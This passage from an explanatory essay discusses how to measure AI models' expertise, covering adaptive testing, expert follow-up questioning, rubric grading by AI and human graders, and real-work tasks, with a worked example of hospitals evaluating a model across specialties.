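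This helps explain why the makers of broad tests use free questions, skip the human baseline or report only an average. With 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, each subject's score has a margin of error of 7 points, while the average has a margin of less than 1 point. But the average doesn't show how scores differ between subjects.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the test-taker's earlier answers. If a student has just solved a hard equation, the examiner would learn almost nothing by asking them to add two and two.

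Under the two-parameter formula from item response theory, the information that a question provides is

*I* = *a*²*p*(1 − *p*)

Here *a* is the question's discrimination and *p* is the test-taker's chance of getting it right. If *a* is 1, a question the test-taker has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25 units of information, and one with a 95% chance provides about 0.05. One question well matched to the test-taker's ability therefore provides about as much information as five easy ones.

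*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks one of the five most informative questions left. It asks at least 30 questions, then stops when the standard error of the estimate is small enough or when it has asked 500. On one benchmark, 41 questions gave an estimate close to the one from all 5,600.

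Zheng, Jiang and colleagues applied the method to medicine in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They used 2,815 private questions from a Chinese national exam and knew each question's difficulty from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The adaptive test needed an average of 37 questions for each of 38 models, and its results correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set.

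Most of that reduction comes from accepting a less precise result. In a simulation where both methods had the same precision target, the adaptive method needed 58 questions and random selection needed 89, so choosing questions well reduced the number by about a third. Zheng and colleagues also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in the same order as the full set. That is surprising, because many neighbouring models had nearly equal scores and the adaptive test allowed a standard error of 0.3, many times larger than the gaps between them.

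The test worked less well for the strongest models because it had too few hard questions. OpenAI's o1 needed 73 questions, while models close to the average student needed about 23. Assuming average discrimination, o1 would have had about a 73% chance of answering even the hardest question correctly. It was more than two standard deviations above the student average, which would put a person in about the top 1%. But this comparison assumes that the questions work the same way for models as for students, which Zheng and colleagues do not claim. The comparison is also with students, not practising physicians.

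Adaptive testing does little to reduce the main expense, which is writing the questions. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running a model through a set of 59,254 questions costs about $1,475, and that an adaptive version would cost under $5. But writing that many good questions could cost millions of dollars, and an adaptive test still needs a large set to choose from. The method is more valuable for testing specialists, whose time costs far more than running a model.

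An adaptive test also usually needs questions of known difficulty. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points this out and proposes a method without this requirement, in which a program checks during the test whether it has enough data. The hospitals could do something similar. If the model scores 60% on the first 100 cardiology questions and the specialists score 85%, the gap is already clear, and the hospitals could save the remaining questions for specialties where the scores are close.

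### Questioning by experts

Follow-up questions like those in the Feigenbaum Test could help distinguish understanding from memorization. Salaudeen and colleagues mention interactive evaluation by people as one way to check whether GPQA scores reflect reasoning.

An expert examiner can cover only a few topics. If the examiner covers eight in an hour and the model handles 85% of them well, the margin of error is roughly 25 percentage points. Different examiners also ask different questions, and they may give too much credit for fluent language, as Collins's tests with physicists suggest.

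Experts could question the model about a random sample of its written answers, with some of the follow-up questions fixed in advance. If the model could defend only 70% of its right answers, the written score would overstate its understanding. Specialists would need the same questioning, since they would also fail to defend some of their right answers.

### Grading long answers with a rubric

A rubric is a list of things a good answer should contain. For a question about chest pain, it might include asking when the pain began and ruling out a heart attack. Rubrics let testers use questions that have no single short answer, but graders still have to decide whether each item is present.

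*PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, measured agreement between graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.589. If about half the rubric items are met, that means the experts agree on roughly 79% of all the items. Two of the three AI graders, at 0.603 and 0.605, agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with them less, at 0.535.

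AI graders can still be biased. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the best AI grader agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences. The AI graders were stricter than the experts. They nearly always agreed when the experts considered a rubric item missing, but they also rejected some items that the experts accepted.

A larger test doesn't correct this kind of error. Suppose 85% of a model's answers are right, and the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. The expected score is

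0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.05 ≈ 77%

Using thousands of questions would make the score very precise, but the AI grader's mistakes would still bias it. The testers could correct for this by having experts grade a random sample of the answers, which would show how often the AI grader makes each kind of mistake. They should estimate these rates separately for models and people, in case the grader gives higher marks to the way models write.

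Agreement among AI graders can't replace this check. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that AI graders disagreed about most. On a set of text summaries, the graders then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

Experts' disagreements also make it hard to define a perfect answer. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' and experts' long answers about research papers on microbes and cancer. The models' answers overlapped with each expert's about as much as the experts' overlapped with one another. The overlap between experts is a sensible standard when no single answer is correct, but overlap doesn't prove an answer is right. GPT-5, one of the models in the study, judged the overlap, though it was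 not told which model wrote each answer. A panel of experts who did not write any of the answers would be a stronger check.

### Tasks from practice

Tasks taken from real work, like those in GDPval, provide the most direct evidence of whether a model can do a job. They measure knowledge less directly, because models often fail them for other reasons. They are also slow to grade, which limits how many a test can include. The 220 tasks that experts compared in GDPval average only five per occupation. A model that truly matched professionals half the time would have about a 94% chance of succeeding on anywhere from one to four of five tasks, so the results are weak evidence about any one occupation.

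With a limited budget, the hospitals would do best to give the model a written test in all ten specialties, then have experts question it and test it on real cases in the fields where it scored close to the specialists. If they planned to let the model advise on treatment, they would save little by skipping the real cases, because neither written answers nor an oral exam would show how it handles an incomplete patient record.
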